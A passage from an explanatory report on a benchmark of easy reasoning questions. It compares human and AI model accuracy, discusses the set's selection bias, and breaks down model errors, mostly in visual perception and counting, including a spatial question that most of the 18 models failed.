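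People would not score 100% either. Individual participants were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original questions, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of four people solved. A person whose errors were independent would get four such questions right in a row only 68% of the time. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, which biases the set against the models. The scores therefore don't show how often a current model fails on easy questions in general.

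About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. More than half of the counting failures were near misses. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's stricter score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. This suggests the model often lacks the right visual information to reason about.

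Failing one question only weakly predicted failing others in the same family, whereas a model with no grasp of a skill such as counting should fail several. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failed question. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced only 11. Something about that question must have been hard for most models.
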